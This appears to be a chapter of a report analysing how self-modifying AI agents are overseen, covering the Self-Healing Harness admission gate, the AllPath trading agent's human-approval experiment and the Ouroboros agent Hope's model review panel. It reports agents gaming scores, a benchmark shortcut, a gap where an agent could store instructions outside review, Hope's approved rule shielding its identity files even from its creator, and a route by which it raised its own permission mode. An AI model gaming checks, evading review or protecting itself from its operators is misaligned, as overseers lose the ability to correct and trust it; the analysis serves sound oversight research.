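1. After each turn, an AI judge scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. The software reacts if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best value so far, or if ten steps pass without a real gain while the best score is still under 0.5.
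2. The software then examines the latest step more closely. If this confirms a failure, it saves the session for later tests. It also leaves the agent a notice.
3. The agent reads the notice, inspects the record of what went wrong, and writes a rule to prevent it.
4. The software replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure, and up to two protected cases, with the new rule in force. A protected case is a saved session together with the scores that were good in it and should stay good.

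The rule applies provisionally while these tests run because the software has to observe its effect. Users can therefore encounter a self-edit before it has passed the gate.

To state the admission rule, let Δⱼ(s) be the score on metric j when the software replays session s, minus the score it recorded when it saved that session. The metrics include task completion and the correct use of tools. Let t be the target metric, the one that the new rule should improve. The software keeps the rule if

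Δₜ(s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session s, and

Δⱼ(s) > −0.05 for every replayed session s and every metric j.

The rule must clearly improve the problem that prompted it in at least one replay, and it must not lower any score in any replay by 0.05 or more, however large its gains.

The software compares each replay with the original recording, so small losses from successive edits add up. If earlier rules have already lowered a protected case's score by 0.03, a new rule that lowers it by another 0.03 will fail. A test that compares each version only with the one before it can miss this accumulated loss, though the software catches it only in the cases it happens to replay. The drawback is that the software can reject a harmless rule because of damage that earlier rules did.

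### Fixes that break something else

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the Self-Healing Harness in 16 pairs of runs, using four models and three benchmarks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the software kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules based on replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that triggered them but made something else worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

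The 55% is a share of rejections. Replays also led to 420 approvals, so about a quarter of the rules that went through a conclusive replay had this fault. The true share could be higher, because two protected cases cover only a little of what a rule might break, and the software doesn't try to pick the most relevant ones. It also saves a session only after confirming a failure in it, so a conversation that went entirely well never becomes a protected case. The share could also be lower, because an agent's score can drop by 0.05 on a second run by chance. The researchers did not measure how often repeating a replay would give the same verdict.

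In environments that don't allow replays, the software monitors the next three sessions instead, without any protected cases. If it has no earlier sessions to compare them with, it keeps the rule even when the failure returns in two of the three. All 70 rules that agents proposed on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, passed this weaker test.

The agents with the Self-Healing Harness had higher average task-completion scores in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were too large to attribute to chance. The study shows that harmful proposals are common, but it doesn't measure how much the gate improves an agent, because the researchers did not run agents that adopted their own rules without a gate. The added oversight raised the total cost by 72% and made runs about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

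The design also assumes that the agent won't try to get around the gate. The agent cannot edit the judge, the saved sessions or the record of decisions, but Tayebati and colleagues offer no defence against an agent that stores instructions elsewhere, manipulates the judge, or writes a rule whose harm the metrics don't capture. Similar protection did not stop the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 from gaming its score.

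### How much loss to allow

A gate that forbids every measurable loss will sometimes block an edit that would help users overall. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when an edit is worth adopting despite some losses. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails. Let L be the amount that the edit adds to overall success by improving results on those tasks, and let δ be an upper limit on its average effect, in either direction, on the tasks that already succeed. Then

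overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ.

If the support agent fails 20% of its conversations and an edit fixes a fifth of those failures, L is 4 percentage points. The edit is certain to help overall if it changes results on the successful conversations by less than 5 points on average, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the agent fails 5% of its conversations, fixing a fifth of those failures adds 1 point, and the limit drops to about 1.05 points.

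Detecting a loss of 1 point instead of 5 takes more than twenty times as many test conversations, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Testing therefore requires more conversations as the agent gets better. Cai and colleagues also show that once an agent performs well enough, their basic rule can't approve any further edit, because the remaining possible gain is smaller than the allowed loss and the measurement error combined.

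An average can also hide a rare but serious failure. An edit could raise the shop's overall score by fixing many routine conversations, even if it occasionally let a large refund through without a colleague's approval. Protected cases are a better safeguard here, especially if a person chooses some of them. The manager could save a conversation in which the $100 check worked and require every future version to pass it. The Self-Healing Harness selects its protected cases automatically, so it doesn't use her knowledge to choose them.

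### Seventy approved rules

Testing rules one at a time can miss harm they cause together, so the Self-Healing Harness also checks the accumulated rule set by replaying all the saved sessions under the current rules. The set fails if any score in any session has dropped by 0.05 or more, even if other scores have improved.

This check did not prevent a decline on AppWorld, a benchmark of requests in simulated everyday apps. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the agent with the Self-Healing Harness scored 0.017 higher on task completion than the plain agent over the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower over the last quarter. From the first quarter to the last, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the text the model read per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the plain agent's. The self-healing agent still scored slightly higher over the whole run, at 0.662 against 0.658,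 so a manager who saw only the final average would have missed the decline.

Tayebati and colleagues give several reasons why the check could not have caught the decline. The check covers only saved sessions, but the decline appeared across all tasks. It reacts to a drop of 0.05 in a single session, but this loss was smaller and spread over many sessions. The agent also looks up its rules as it needs them, so a replay may not reproduce the search through a crowded rule set that caused the trouble in live use.

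More rules don't always make an agent worse. On the same benchmark with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent stayed ahead in all four quarters while its active rules grew from 10 to 47. Of the five model and benchmark combinations with figures for each quarter, the agent's advantage rose in three and fell in two.

The decline with Luna may have happened because the rules contradicted one another or because too many of them were competing for the model's attention, but the data don't show which. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) reports a related kind of competition in GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's prompt. GEPA's final advantage shrank from +5.8 to +0.9 when updates for four groups of tasks had to share one prompt.

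One response is to test edits together before adopting them. In *Sports Agent* (2026), a system for analysing data through conversation, software first validates each edit alone and then replays the successful ones as a group. It also consolidates the harness, because a system that only adds text becomes more redundant and complex. A final check confirms that the new version is no worse than the old one. Consolidation resembles the repair in the telecom test, where compliance recovered after a structural edit replaced the reminders.

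### What a person reading the diffs might have caught

Software and language models made all the decisions in these experiments. Neither study gave the same diffs to a human reviewer, so any claim about how well one would have done is an inference.

In the telecom case, a reviewer who saw only the sixth diff would have seen just another reminder. The human-approval option might not even have sent it to her, since a reminder looks less risky than a code change. She would have had a better chance of catching the problem if she had seen all six reminders together, because contradictions between instructions are visible in the text. But the critic had noted that the edits were accumulating and still approved the next one because the figures were good, and a busy manager could easily do the same.

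*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026) provides the closest evidence about human readers. The researchers adapted harnesses to one kind of programming task and then to another. One harness solved 94.0% of a set of bug-fixing tasks, but only 32.0% after five more rounds of edits aimed at writing new features. The researchers read the diffs between the harnesses before and after such five-round runs, studied the tasks that had begun to fail, and linked about 96% of these failures to a type of conflict they had found in the diffs. Most involved a check that suited only the newer kind of task. In one harness that had moved from writing tests to fixing bugs, the final check now required a change to the program itself, so it blocked correct answers to the old tasks because those answers contained only tests.

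People can evidently find such conflicts in the text. But Zhao and colleagues already knew which tasks had failed, and a manager who approves edits in advance does not. They also read five rounds of changes together, while a reviewer who sees one diff at a time might not notice that a check has gradually reversed its meaning.

Other losses can't be seen in the prompt, such as a drop in the success rate on some task from 90% to 85%. The rules in the Self-Healing Harness average 348 characters, so 70 of them come to roughly 4,000 words, which a manager could read in about twenty minutes. But the number of possible interactions between rules grows much faster than the reading time. Many of the 211 harmful rules would probably have looked fine to her, because each came with evidence that it had helped with a real failure. Tayebati and colleagues give the example of a rule that tells an agent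 to check the file path before any destructive action. Few reviewers would object to it, but it could still make the agent worse at something else.

A human reviewer is more useful where no metric measures the harm. The support agent's three refund edits could pass every replay of the shop's saved conversations, but a manager who reads the full set of rules and knows why the 30-day limit exists might still object.

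## AllPath: one live trading agent with and without human approval

The experiments with HarnessX and the Self-Healing Harness did not show what a person would have done with the same diffs. AllPath, a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026, provides a small record of one person reviewing an agent's proposed changes. Every night the agent reviews its day and may propose changes to its own trading strategies. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) reports on two periods. For two and a half weeks, each proposal needed approval from the operator, Tian Zhang, who wrote the paper with Meng Li. For the next five weeks, proposals took effect once they had passed software checks.

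### Strategy files and the programs that use them

The agent trades on a paper account, where a broker simulates orders at live market prices and no real money changes hands. Each strategy is a readable text file with four parts:

- the thesis, which explains why the agent holds a share and what would prove the reasoning wrong;
- the rules, such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170";
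- the authorization, which determines whether a triggered rule only notifies the operator, queues an order for approval, or trades at once within fixed risk limits;
- the status, such as "draft" or "active".

Ordinary software, with no language model involved, checks market prices against the rules of active strategies every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. A chat agent answers the operator's questions and can propose orders or changes to a strategy, but it cannot approve anything.

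The nightly session starts after the market closes. Software compiles a briefing from the day's trades, price moves and strategy files and sends it to a model, which was Claude Opus 5 during the study. The model can investigate further in up to 12 rounds of tool calls, then writes a report. It has no tool for placing orders or editing the strategy files, so it can change the files only by submitting a proposal.

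### The path of one proposal

Zhang illustrates the approval screen with a proposal to raise the price at which the agent sells its Nvidia shares from $140 to $150. A proposal like this goes through four steps:

1. The agent submits a new version of the file with a written rationale. Software checks that it can read the file, that the strategy exists, that the version number has gone up, and that the authorization and status are the same as before.
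2. The proposal enters a queue, together with a copy of the file that the agent started from.
3. When the operator opens the proposal, software compares it with the file as it stands at that moment and displays the diff. A warning appears if the file has changed since the agent wrote the proposal. The operator can approve or reject the proposal as a whole.
4. After approval, software repeats its checks. It applies the change only if the current file matches the saved copy byte for byte. Otherwise the proposal returns to the queue and the file stays as it was.

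The last two steps protect the operator from stale diffs. Suppose the agent writes two proposals from the same file, in which the selling price is $140. The first raises the price to $150. The second changes only a rule about taking profits, but contains the whole file, including the old $140 price. If the operator approves the first and then the second, the price goes back to $140. A diff saved when the agent wrote the second proposal would show only the new profit rule, while one made after the first approval would also show the price change. An independent reviewer found a fault of this kind in AllPath's code before it went into use.

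*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of approval records. A log entry recording Alice's approval doesn't identify the version she saw. The paper proposes storing each approval with a fingerprint of the exact item, the evidence on the reviewer's screen and the version of the policy in force. A separate component then compares this record with the pending action, and only that component holds the credential needed to act. The paper tests the idea on records of past decisions and on artificial plans, so it has no results yet from a working approval system.

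AllPath ties an approval to the file but not to all the evidence behind the proposal. If the market falls 5% while a proposal waits, the file is unchanged, so the approval still goes through, even if the agent's argument depended on the old price. The screen for approving a single order shows the live price and how far it has moved since the rule fired, but the screen for approving a strategy change, which can affect many later orders, shows neither.

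### Freezing the fields that govern authority

A nightly proposal may change only the thesis and the rules. The agent therefore cannot give itself permission to trade without approval, or take a strategy out of monitoring. Only the operator can set the risk limits, the choice of models and the account credentials. Without this restriction, one careless approval of a long diff could remove the need for all later approvals.

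The freeze leaves some gaps. If the operator has already authorized a strategy to trade by itself, a new rule in that strategy can trade without approval. The agent could also leave a strategy active but make a rule useless, for example by setting the selling price of a $200 share to $1. The file also records whether each rule is armed, meaning ready to fire, separately from the status of the whole strategy. The agent's automatic revisions changed that setting 12 times during the study, but Zhang does not report whether they switched rules on or off.

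Human approval also doesn't cover the agent's memory, where it writes notes that it reads in later sessions, though Zhang calls strategy proposals its only means of changing its future behavior. Software screens the notes for planted instructions and logs each change, and the operator can edit them, but no person has to approve them. By the end of the study, the paper account held 141 of these "lessons". So even in the first period, when a person had to approve changes to the strategy files, the agent could still edit another part of its harness without approval.

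### Four approvals and two vetoes

From 11 to 27 August, the nightly sessions produced six proposals, all of which passed the software checks. The operator approved four and vetoed two.

The first proposal repaired a mistake that had disabled a risk limit. The Nvidia strategy was supposed to stop buying once the shares reached a certain fraction of the account. It stated its target as a decimal, 0.2 for 20%, but the buying rules required the position to be "less than 12", meaning 12%. A position measured as a decimal can hardly exceed 1, so the condition was always true and never prevented a purchase. The agent noticed the mismatch, replaced the limits with 0.16 and 0.2, and wrote the decimal convention into the thesis. The software had accepted the faulty rule because it was a valid comparison of two numbers. A test that every weight lies between 0 and 1 would have caught the mistake, but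 somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

The same proposal also deleted a rule for buying more shares when the price broke upwards. The agent argued that a purchase made under this rule that day had raised the average price paid by 2.4%. An operator can check the repair with arithmetic, but whether to keep the buying rule is a judgement about trading strategy. The screen lets the operator only approve or reject the whole proposal, so an operator who wanted the repair had to accept the deletion too. Splitting the changes into two proposals would have let the operator decide on each separately.

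The vetoes, on 21 and 27 August, concerned the chipmakers TSMC and Nvidia. Prices had risen so far above the levels set in the rules for buying after a dip that those rules were unlikely to trigger a purchase. The agent proposed buying some shares near the current price and, for Nvidia, also raising the limit on the size of the position. In its rationale, it described this as buying at a price level that had held before, not as chasing a rally. Neither proposal mentioned the operator's belief that chip shares move in cycles. The operator saw the rally as a swing within a cycle and preferred to wait for lower prices.

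Zhang concludes that software could not have made these vetoes, because both views of the market were consistent and both proposals obeyed every rule. That is convincing for the checks AllPath had. But once the operator has stated the belief, someone could add it to the agent's instructions or write a rule that forbids purchases close to a recent high. In part, the human gate brought out a preference that nobody had written down.

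The vetoes don't show that the operator was right. Zhang reports no returns, and the operator recorded the explanation for the vetoes from memory on 12 September, about two to three weeks after the decisions.

### How much the wait for approval matters

The six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours and ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, with the longest wait including a weekend. Zhang gives this delay as part of the reason for trying the agent without human approval.

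For nightly changes, the typical delay probably had little effect on trading. The US stock market closes at 4 p.m. and reopens at 9:30 the next morning. If the agent submits a proposal at 8 p.m. and the operator approves it 8.8 hours later, the new rule is in place before 5 a.m. It first applies when the market opens, as it would if it had taken effect within two minutes. The 80.7-hour wait, however, must have included at least one full trading day under the old rules. On this evidence, removing the approval gate saved more of the operator's attention than trading time.

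Delay matters more for single orders during the day. Twelve share orders went through the approval queue over the study, and the operator approved eleven. According to one of the agent's notes, approval took roughly 20 to 120 minutes, long enough for volatile shares to cross back over the price that had triggered the order. A rule to sell Micron shares above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, about 1.1% lower. The agent then wrote a note, which needed no approval, to treat each trigger price as a zone extending about 1% on either side and not to count a trade inside the zone as a fault in the rule. It had adapted to slow approval by planning to judge its rules less strictly.

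Letting an earlier approval cover later cases can shorten the queue. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that, under an exact match, an earlier approval could have covered only 0.9% of 33,056 code changes that agents had proposed to software projects. Rules that skip review for a whole class of cases save more time, but they can be badly wrong. In a set of translations, one rule let short, supposedly low-risk passages through without review. For about 63% of the passages it added to the unreviewed group, the recorded human decision had been different.

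### Fifty-six changes without a human gate

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, nightly proposals took effect as soon as they passed the software checks. The agent made 56 changes this way, each within about two minutes of proposing it. Of these, 32 affected the paper account and 24 affected a "shadow" account that records the operator's real holdings. The agent can't trade in the shadow account, which was added to the nightly routine on 14 September.

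The checks rejected none of the 56 proposals, but this is almost no evidence of the proposals' quality. The checks test only whether a proposal fits the current file and leaves the frozen fields unchanged. They would have accepted both changes that the operator vetoed in August.

The changes were substantial and affected 20 strategies. Forty-nine edited existing rules, and 16 added a total of 19 new ones. The agent moved four stop-losses (prices that trigger a sale to limit losses) closer to the market price and five further away, so the changes did not consistently increase or reduce risk.

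All 56 changes also rewrote the thesis. This makes later inspection harder, because a reader would use the thesis to judge the rules. After a few rewrites, the thesis and the rules may match each other but not the plan the operator originally accepted, since the agent wrote both. AllPath keeps every version of each file, so an operator can compare the current thesis with the first one, but has to choose to do so.

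### Review after the change

The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added, making the changes through the chat agent. The median time from addition to removal was eight days, with a range of one to 17. Four of the 11 were copies of one exit rule for options (contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price), which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed from all four on 8 September. Four of the 11 lags are therefore the same eight days, and the median reflects at most eight separate decisions. The operator had little time to remove rules added in late September before the count ended, so the final share removed could be higher than 11 in 19 and the typical lag longer.

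Zhang interprets the removals as changing when oversight happens, not eliminating it. Other users seem to make a similar shift as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users of the company's coding agent use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people who have used the agent longer allow it more autonomy.

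The removals show that the operator was still reading the rules and was willing to overrule the agent, but not that review after a change replaced approval before it. With a gate, each of the 56 changes would have needed a decision. Without one, the operator examined what they happened to notice, and the records don't show how much that was. The agent also edited the conditions of existing rules 67 times, and none of these conditions returned to its previous value. The operator may have agreed with all 67 edits, or may have overlooked some, since a changed number in an old rule is harder to notice than a new rule. Zhang also cautions that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, because an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons.

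The old rules remain in force while a proposal waits at a gate, whereas unreviewed rules are in force during an eight-day lag after the change. The options rule of 31 August was in place for four full trading days, because the period included a weekend and Labor Day. With one check every 15 to 60 minutes, software would have tested it 26 to 104 times in each active strategy before its removal. AllPath always trades on options rules without approval, so the operator would have had no second chance to stop a trade.

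Chip shares can move a lot in that time. On 28 September, during the period without a gate, AMD fell 3.74%, according to NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%*. An $8,000 purchase at the previous close would have lost about $300.

AllPath limits such losses because a rule normally fires only once, until the operator arms it again, and because software caps the value of each order. If k bad buying rules each fire once, the cap is C, and the shares then fall by a fraction m, the loss is at most

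k × C × m.

With four rules, each capped at $8,000, a 10% fall would lose $3,200. The online shop's support agent has no such cap. At 500 conversations a day, a bad refund rule left in place for eight days applies to 4,000 conversations.

AllPath also has a circuit breaker. If the account falls by more than a set fraction from its highest value, nightly proposals have to wait for approval again until the operator resets the breaker. The breaker never tripped during the study, so how well it works in practice is unknown. It would be slow to react to a single bad rule, because if one stock makes up a tenth of the account and loses 30%, the account falls by only 3%. Changes made before the breaker trips stay in force.

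### Fifty-three approvals out of 57

The chat agent's proposals needed human approval throughout, including the five weeks when the nightly proposals did not. In those weeks, the chat agent proposed 57 strategy changes. The operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer proposals replaced the other three before any decision. Approving 98% of the 54 decided proposals looks like rubber-stamping.

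The high approval rate is unsurprising. These proposals came out of the operator's own conversations with the agent, so many of them presumably carried out what the operator had just asked for. In those cases, approval meant checking that the new file matched the request. The operator also removed the agent's 11 rules through some of the 53 approvals, so the high rate partly reflects the operator correcting the agent. The same person had vetoed two of the six nightly proposals in August.

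None of this proves that the operator read all 53 carefully. An approval rate is informative only when compared with the share of proposals that were faulty. If that share was 2%, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, but if it was 20%, about 11 of the 54 proposals were faulty and the operator stopped at most one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends comparing how often a reviewer overrules a machine with the machine's measured error rate, and planting known faults among the cases to see how many the reviewer catches. AllPath's operator could have tested this with a few proposals containing a weight limit of 12 instead of 0.12.

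Ordinary approval records can't replace such a test. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines how coding agents' changes reached the main code at a financial technology startup. The records there showed which account had approved a change, when, and in which version, but gave only weak evidence of how thorough the review was. While the approval rule was in force, every change to the main code had an approval on record, but for 71 of these changes, an agent had submitted the approval through a person's account. AllPath's agents have no tool for approving proposals, so its 53 approvals are at least better evidence that a person made the decision.

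### Strategies that nobody was watching

At one point all four of the agent's live strategies had the status "draft". The monitoring software checks only active strategies, so for days it did not check their rules, including those that should have triggered share sales to limit a loss. Every page of the interface showed the strategies as normal. The operator eventually found the problem by hand.

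Reading the diffs carefully would not have helped, because the unchanged status would not have appeared among the altered lines. The operator could have debated whether to sell at $140 or $150 while neither rule was running. Reading the whole strategy on screen would not have helped either, because the screen didn't show what the status meant. The agent couldn't correct the status because the field was frozen, although the problem could have been included in a nightly report.

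Zhang fixed this with a permanent "not monitored" badge wherever such a strategy appears and a line giving the time of the last price check. The approval screen now also shows the frozen fields, even though a proposal cannot change them.

Other screens misled the operator in smaller ways. One showed the time when the agent submitted an order, 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, as the time of the trade. The trade happened at 9:34 the next morning, so the operator was wrong about the position for 17 hours. During the period without a gate, the broker's system returned a response that looked successful but contained no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five single-use rules on trades that never happened. The operator discovered this by reading the journal.

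These cases matter when judging a human reviewer because, as Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a reviewer can seem ineffective when the interface has hidden the evidence. A company could test for this, for example by pausing one strategy and asking the reviewer which ones are running.

### Comparing the two periods

We can't tell from the results which arrangement was safer, because the two periods came one after the other. The market rose in August and behaved differently in September, and the agent's proposals changed with it. The chat agent and the nightly session both ran during the second period, in the same market, but the chat proposals started from the operator's requests, so they are a poor substitute for nightly proposals that needed human approval. Zhang therefore claims only that certain events happened, such as vetoes of proposals that had passed every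 check.

Six decisions are also too few to estimate what the operator would have stopped in the second period. Two vetoes in six would correspond to about 19 in 56, but the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 4% to 78%, or from two vetoes to 44. This also assumes that the later proposals resembled the earlier ones.

Only one person reviewed the changes, and that person also built the system and co-wrote the paper. An operator who knows every field of a strategy file will probably catch more than a customer who bought the agent as a product. The counts come from a private ledger. Since 31 August, the agent has published a daily journal of the paper-trading account, which outsiders can compare with the later figures, but the journal doesn't cover the two vetoes or the weeks when changes needed human approval.

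The operator had no real money at stake. Zhang suggests that someone with savings at risk might watch more closely, or might overrule the agent out of anxiety. Zhang also calls the findings about human review a lower bound, but that doesn't follow if the direction of the effect is unknown. A stronger study would randomly assign strategies to run with or without human approval during the same weeks, with several operators who had no part in building the agent.

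## Ouroboros: an agent that rewrites its core code under review by other models

Ouroboros is an open-source agent that can rewrite the program that runs it, including its prompts, tools and core code, whereas AllPath's agent could change only the thesis and the rules in its strategy files. A panel of language models reviews each change, and no person has to approve it. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe the design and its longest-running public deployment, an agent named Hope that had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026.

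### Seven commits a day

Hope talks with people through seven channels, including web chat, Telegram, email and voice calls. About 3,600 people had used them by August. Its code had grown to 175,755 lines, and its models had cost $110,600 for conversations and self-modification combined.

Each change is saved as a commit in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier version of the files. Razzhigaev and colleagues count 1,085 self-modification commits, or nearly seven a day, and report that the agent wrote 94.2% of its commits. Someone reading 400 lines an hour would need about 11 working weeks to read the code once. At its average rate, Hope would make more than 500 commits in that time.

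Changes start in two ways. In what the researchers call free evolution, the agent's task is to improve itself. It inspects its code and makes a change, and finishing one cycle can schedule the next. Other changes start during ordinary work, when a failed task, a rejected commit or a complaint exposes a fault. User suggestions go into the same backlog as faults the agent has found, and the agent decides which to pursue. In AllPath's first weeks, the agent proposed changes and a person decided on them, whereas Hope's users can propose changes but have no vote.

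### The path of a commit

A change to the core code goes through six steps:

1. The agent edits its files and stages the diff, which means marking the exact changes for the next commit.
2. Ordinary software runs preflight checks on the version number, the size of the code and the boundaries set for data.
3. Software computes a fingerprint of the staged diff, a short code that changes if anything in the diff changes.
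4. The panel of models reads the diff and can block it. If too few reviewers give a verdict, the result can't count as a clean pass. In a setting called max, another model also judges the change against the whole codebase.
5. Software computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if it differs from the first.
6. The commit goes through, and later tasks run on the new code.

The second fingerprint prevents the agent from submitting a harmless diff and then changing it during review. AllPath's comparison with a saved copy of the file serves a similar purpose. Neither check improves the review itself, so reviewers can still approve a diff because they misunderstood it.

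A rollback restores an earlier reviewed version without a new review, so a fault in the review code can't block its own repair. Other software checks the health of a new version and restores an old one after a crash. A version that runs smoothly but treats users badly would not trigger this automatic rollback.

### From a repeated message to a new filter

People in Hope's public channels noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice. They could complain, but their messages could not directly commit code, restart the agent or run commands. The agent traced the fault to code that sent messages a second time. It then wrote a guard that blocks word-for-word repeats. The guard passed review and became part of the running agent.

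A careful reviewer would ask whether the guard also blocks correct repeats. If the online shop's support agent refunds two $20 orders for the same customer, it may need to send the same confirmation twice. Razzhigaev and colleagues include neither the diff nor the reviewers' comments, so readers can't tell whether the panel considered such cases.

The agent also entered the fault in a register of recurring errors, which is meant to encourage repairs to a whole class of error instead of a single instance. By August the register held 40 classes with 659 recurrences, or about 16 per class. The published total doesn't separate recurrences before a fix from those after it, so it doesn't show how often accepted fixes work.

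### What people control

The owner chooses one of three modes:

- In *light* mode, the agent cannot edit its own code.
- In *advanced* mode, it can edit ordinary code but not the governance files.
- In *pro* mode, it can also edit governance files, subject to review.

As of April 2026, Joi Lab's *Ouroboros*, the project page for the desktop version, lists the files that *advanced* mode protects. They include safety files, build scripts and the constitution, a document of numbered principles that the agent keeps in view during every task. In *pro* mode, the model reviewers judge changes to these files too, so an agent could change its own rules without a person reading the diff. The August paper adds some limits, such as a ban on replacing the entire constitution, but doesn't state which mode Hope used.

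*Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent* (2026) compares this with Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which cannot modify its own runtime. According to the paper, a person reviews any change to Codex CLI's rules file. An owner of a self-modifying agent could likewise require human review only for changes to governance files. Approving seven commits a day may be too much work, but changes to governance files should be much rarer.

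The spending limit is outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise it. Hope's models cost about $690 a day on average, so a limit restricts how much the agent can do, including how often it can rewrite itself, but not the damage a single change can do. Rewriting the shop's refund rule might cost a few cents in model use and thousands of dollars in refunds. A limit also depends on counting spending correctly. According to the changelog in Razzhigaev's *Ouroboros* (2026), the project page of the first version, the budget at one time left out everything the agent spent on background activity.

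The operator can also stop the agent with the command "/panic". The supervisor, a separate program that starts and monitors the agent, reads this command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes, so the agent can't refuse or delay. However, the operator has to notice a problem first, and stopping the agent doesn't reveal which commit caused it.

### Keeping the controls binding

Razzhigaev and colleagues argue that the process that makes an agent more capable can also weaken the controls on its later actions. They say this can happen through changes to tests, review rules, recovery procedures or the choice of model. An agent that picks its own models could switch to one that refuses fewer requests or costs far more, while users still see the same interface. Ouroboros therefore records a change of model as a configuration change and reserves model settings for the operator's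 private channel.

Their general answer is to separate the code that evolves from the authority that decides whether a new version goes live. The supervisor, the spending limit and the stop command follow this principle. Review follows it less well, because the review logic is in the same repository that the agent edits. If the panel approved a change that made reviewers more lenient, every later commit would face the weaker review.

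The project's history shows that the concern is realistic. In the first version, a panel of three models approved a revision of the constitution under which no command, "including creator's", could delete the files that define the agent's identity. Most owners would want to read a change that limits their authority. Under the constitution in the August paper, the operator's power to shut down, roll back or replace the agent takes priority over the agent's agency. Joi Lab also reports that the agent had shown a way to raise its own mode during a task, and that the project has since closed that route.

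No recorded episode in Hope's deployment involved resistance to a shutdown. This is weak evidence, since Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many shutdowns took place or whether anyone tested the command under difficult conditions. They describe one incident in which nearly all uncommitted working files disappeared, and a previously built rescue mechanism started before the operator reset the system. They conclude that the agent's own rescue functions may evolve, but that the supervisor must keep the power to halt or replace the agent.

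### What the model reviewers add

The panel can review every diff at any hour, which no operator of Hope could keep up for long. Unlike AllPath's software checks, model reviewers can also assess the purpose of a change.

The whole-codebase reviewer could catch a harmful combination of edits, like the support agent's three refund edits, that a reviewer reading diffs one at a time might miss. But it works only in the max setting, and the paper doesn't report how much of Hope's history had it switched on.

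Reading the whole codebase gets harder for models too as the code grows. Hope's deep self-review, which is separate from the commit panel, began to fail because there was more material than the model could take in. The agent fixed this by selecting which files to include, favoring those that many others connect to. This is a sensible way to keep the core code in view, but the agent itself rewrote how files are chosen for its reviewer. An isolated file containing a harmful rule could be left out.

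The value of several reviewers depends on how different their mistakes are. Suppose that each of three models misses 20% of faulty diffs and that one objection is enough to block a commit. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a fault with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. If they all miss the same faults, the figure stays at 20%. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. In the April desktop version, an owner with a single model provider could get a panel with two different models in its three seats, one of them the agent's own main model. If the owner had chosen the same model for both roles, all three seats went to copies of it.

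### Why the block rate doesn't show how many faults get through

The panel reviewed 1,522 attempted self-edits, and its recent block rate was 63.5%. That rate shows that the panel often blocks edits but, like the approval rate of AllPath's operator, it doesn't show how many faulty changes get through. In the two invented cases below, the panel blocks 64 of 100 attempts, 60 of which are faulty.

| | Faulty attempts blocked | Sound attempts blocked | Faulty attempts accepted | Sound attempts accepted |
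|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate panel | 60 | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| Inaccurate panel | 40 | 24 | 20 | 16 |

An owner who saw only the block rate could not tell these panels apart, even though more than half of the commits the second panel accepts are faulty.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. If the panel had blocked 63.5% of all 1,522 attempts, only about 556 would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. If every commit came from a counted attempt, the panel blocked about 29% of attempts over the whole period, which would mean that either the reviewers have become stricter or the agent's proposals have become worse. Some commits may also have entered without a counted review. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

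Repeated attempts could raise the number of missed faults. The agent can revise a blocked change and resubmit it, and it draws ideas for improvement from reviewers' objections. This should mostly produce better code. But if a fault survives every revision and the panel has an independent 10% chance of missing it each time, the chance that it gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't say how many of the 1,522 attempts were resubmissions.

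Outsiders can't yet fill these gaps, because the review figures come from a redacted export of Hope's records. Razzhigaev's *Ouroboros benchmark evidence* shares task records from the benchmark runs, but it listed no review records from Hope in August. Planting faults would test the panel, as it could have tested AllPath's operator. If the panel caught all of 60 planted faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind would probably be below 5%. Experts could also read a random sample of accepted commits, which might reveal kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

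### The scores belong to a frozen version

With Claude Opus 5, Ouroboros completed 86.97% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the set of command-line tasks used with the Self-Healing Harness. The researchers then found that one trial had passed by using an unintended shortcut and lowered the score to 86.74%. They called the result the best reported on this benchmark. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* has since listed a score of 87.4% for Codex CLI with GPT-6 Astra, which is higher by an amount within the margin of error. Because the two agents used different models, their scores don't show whether self-modification helped.

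The researchers ran all five benchmark campaigns on frozen copies with self-modification switched off. This makes the results reproducible, and a company could review and release a frozen copy as it would the product of an offline search. Hope belongs to a separate lineage that kept changing, so none of these scores describes it. At Hope's average pace of change, a test of the live agent would be about 200 commits out of date after a month.

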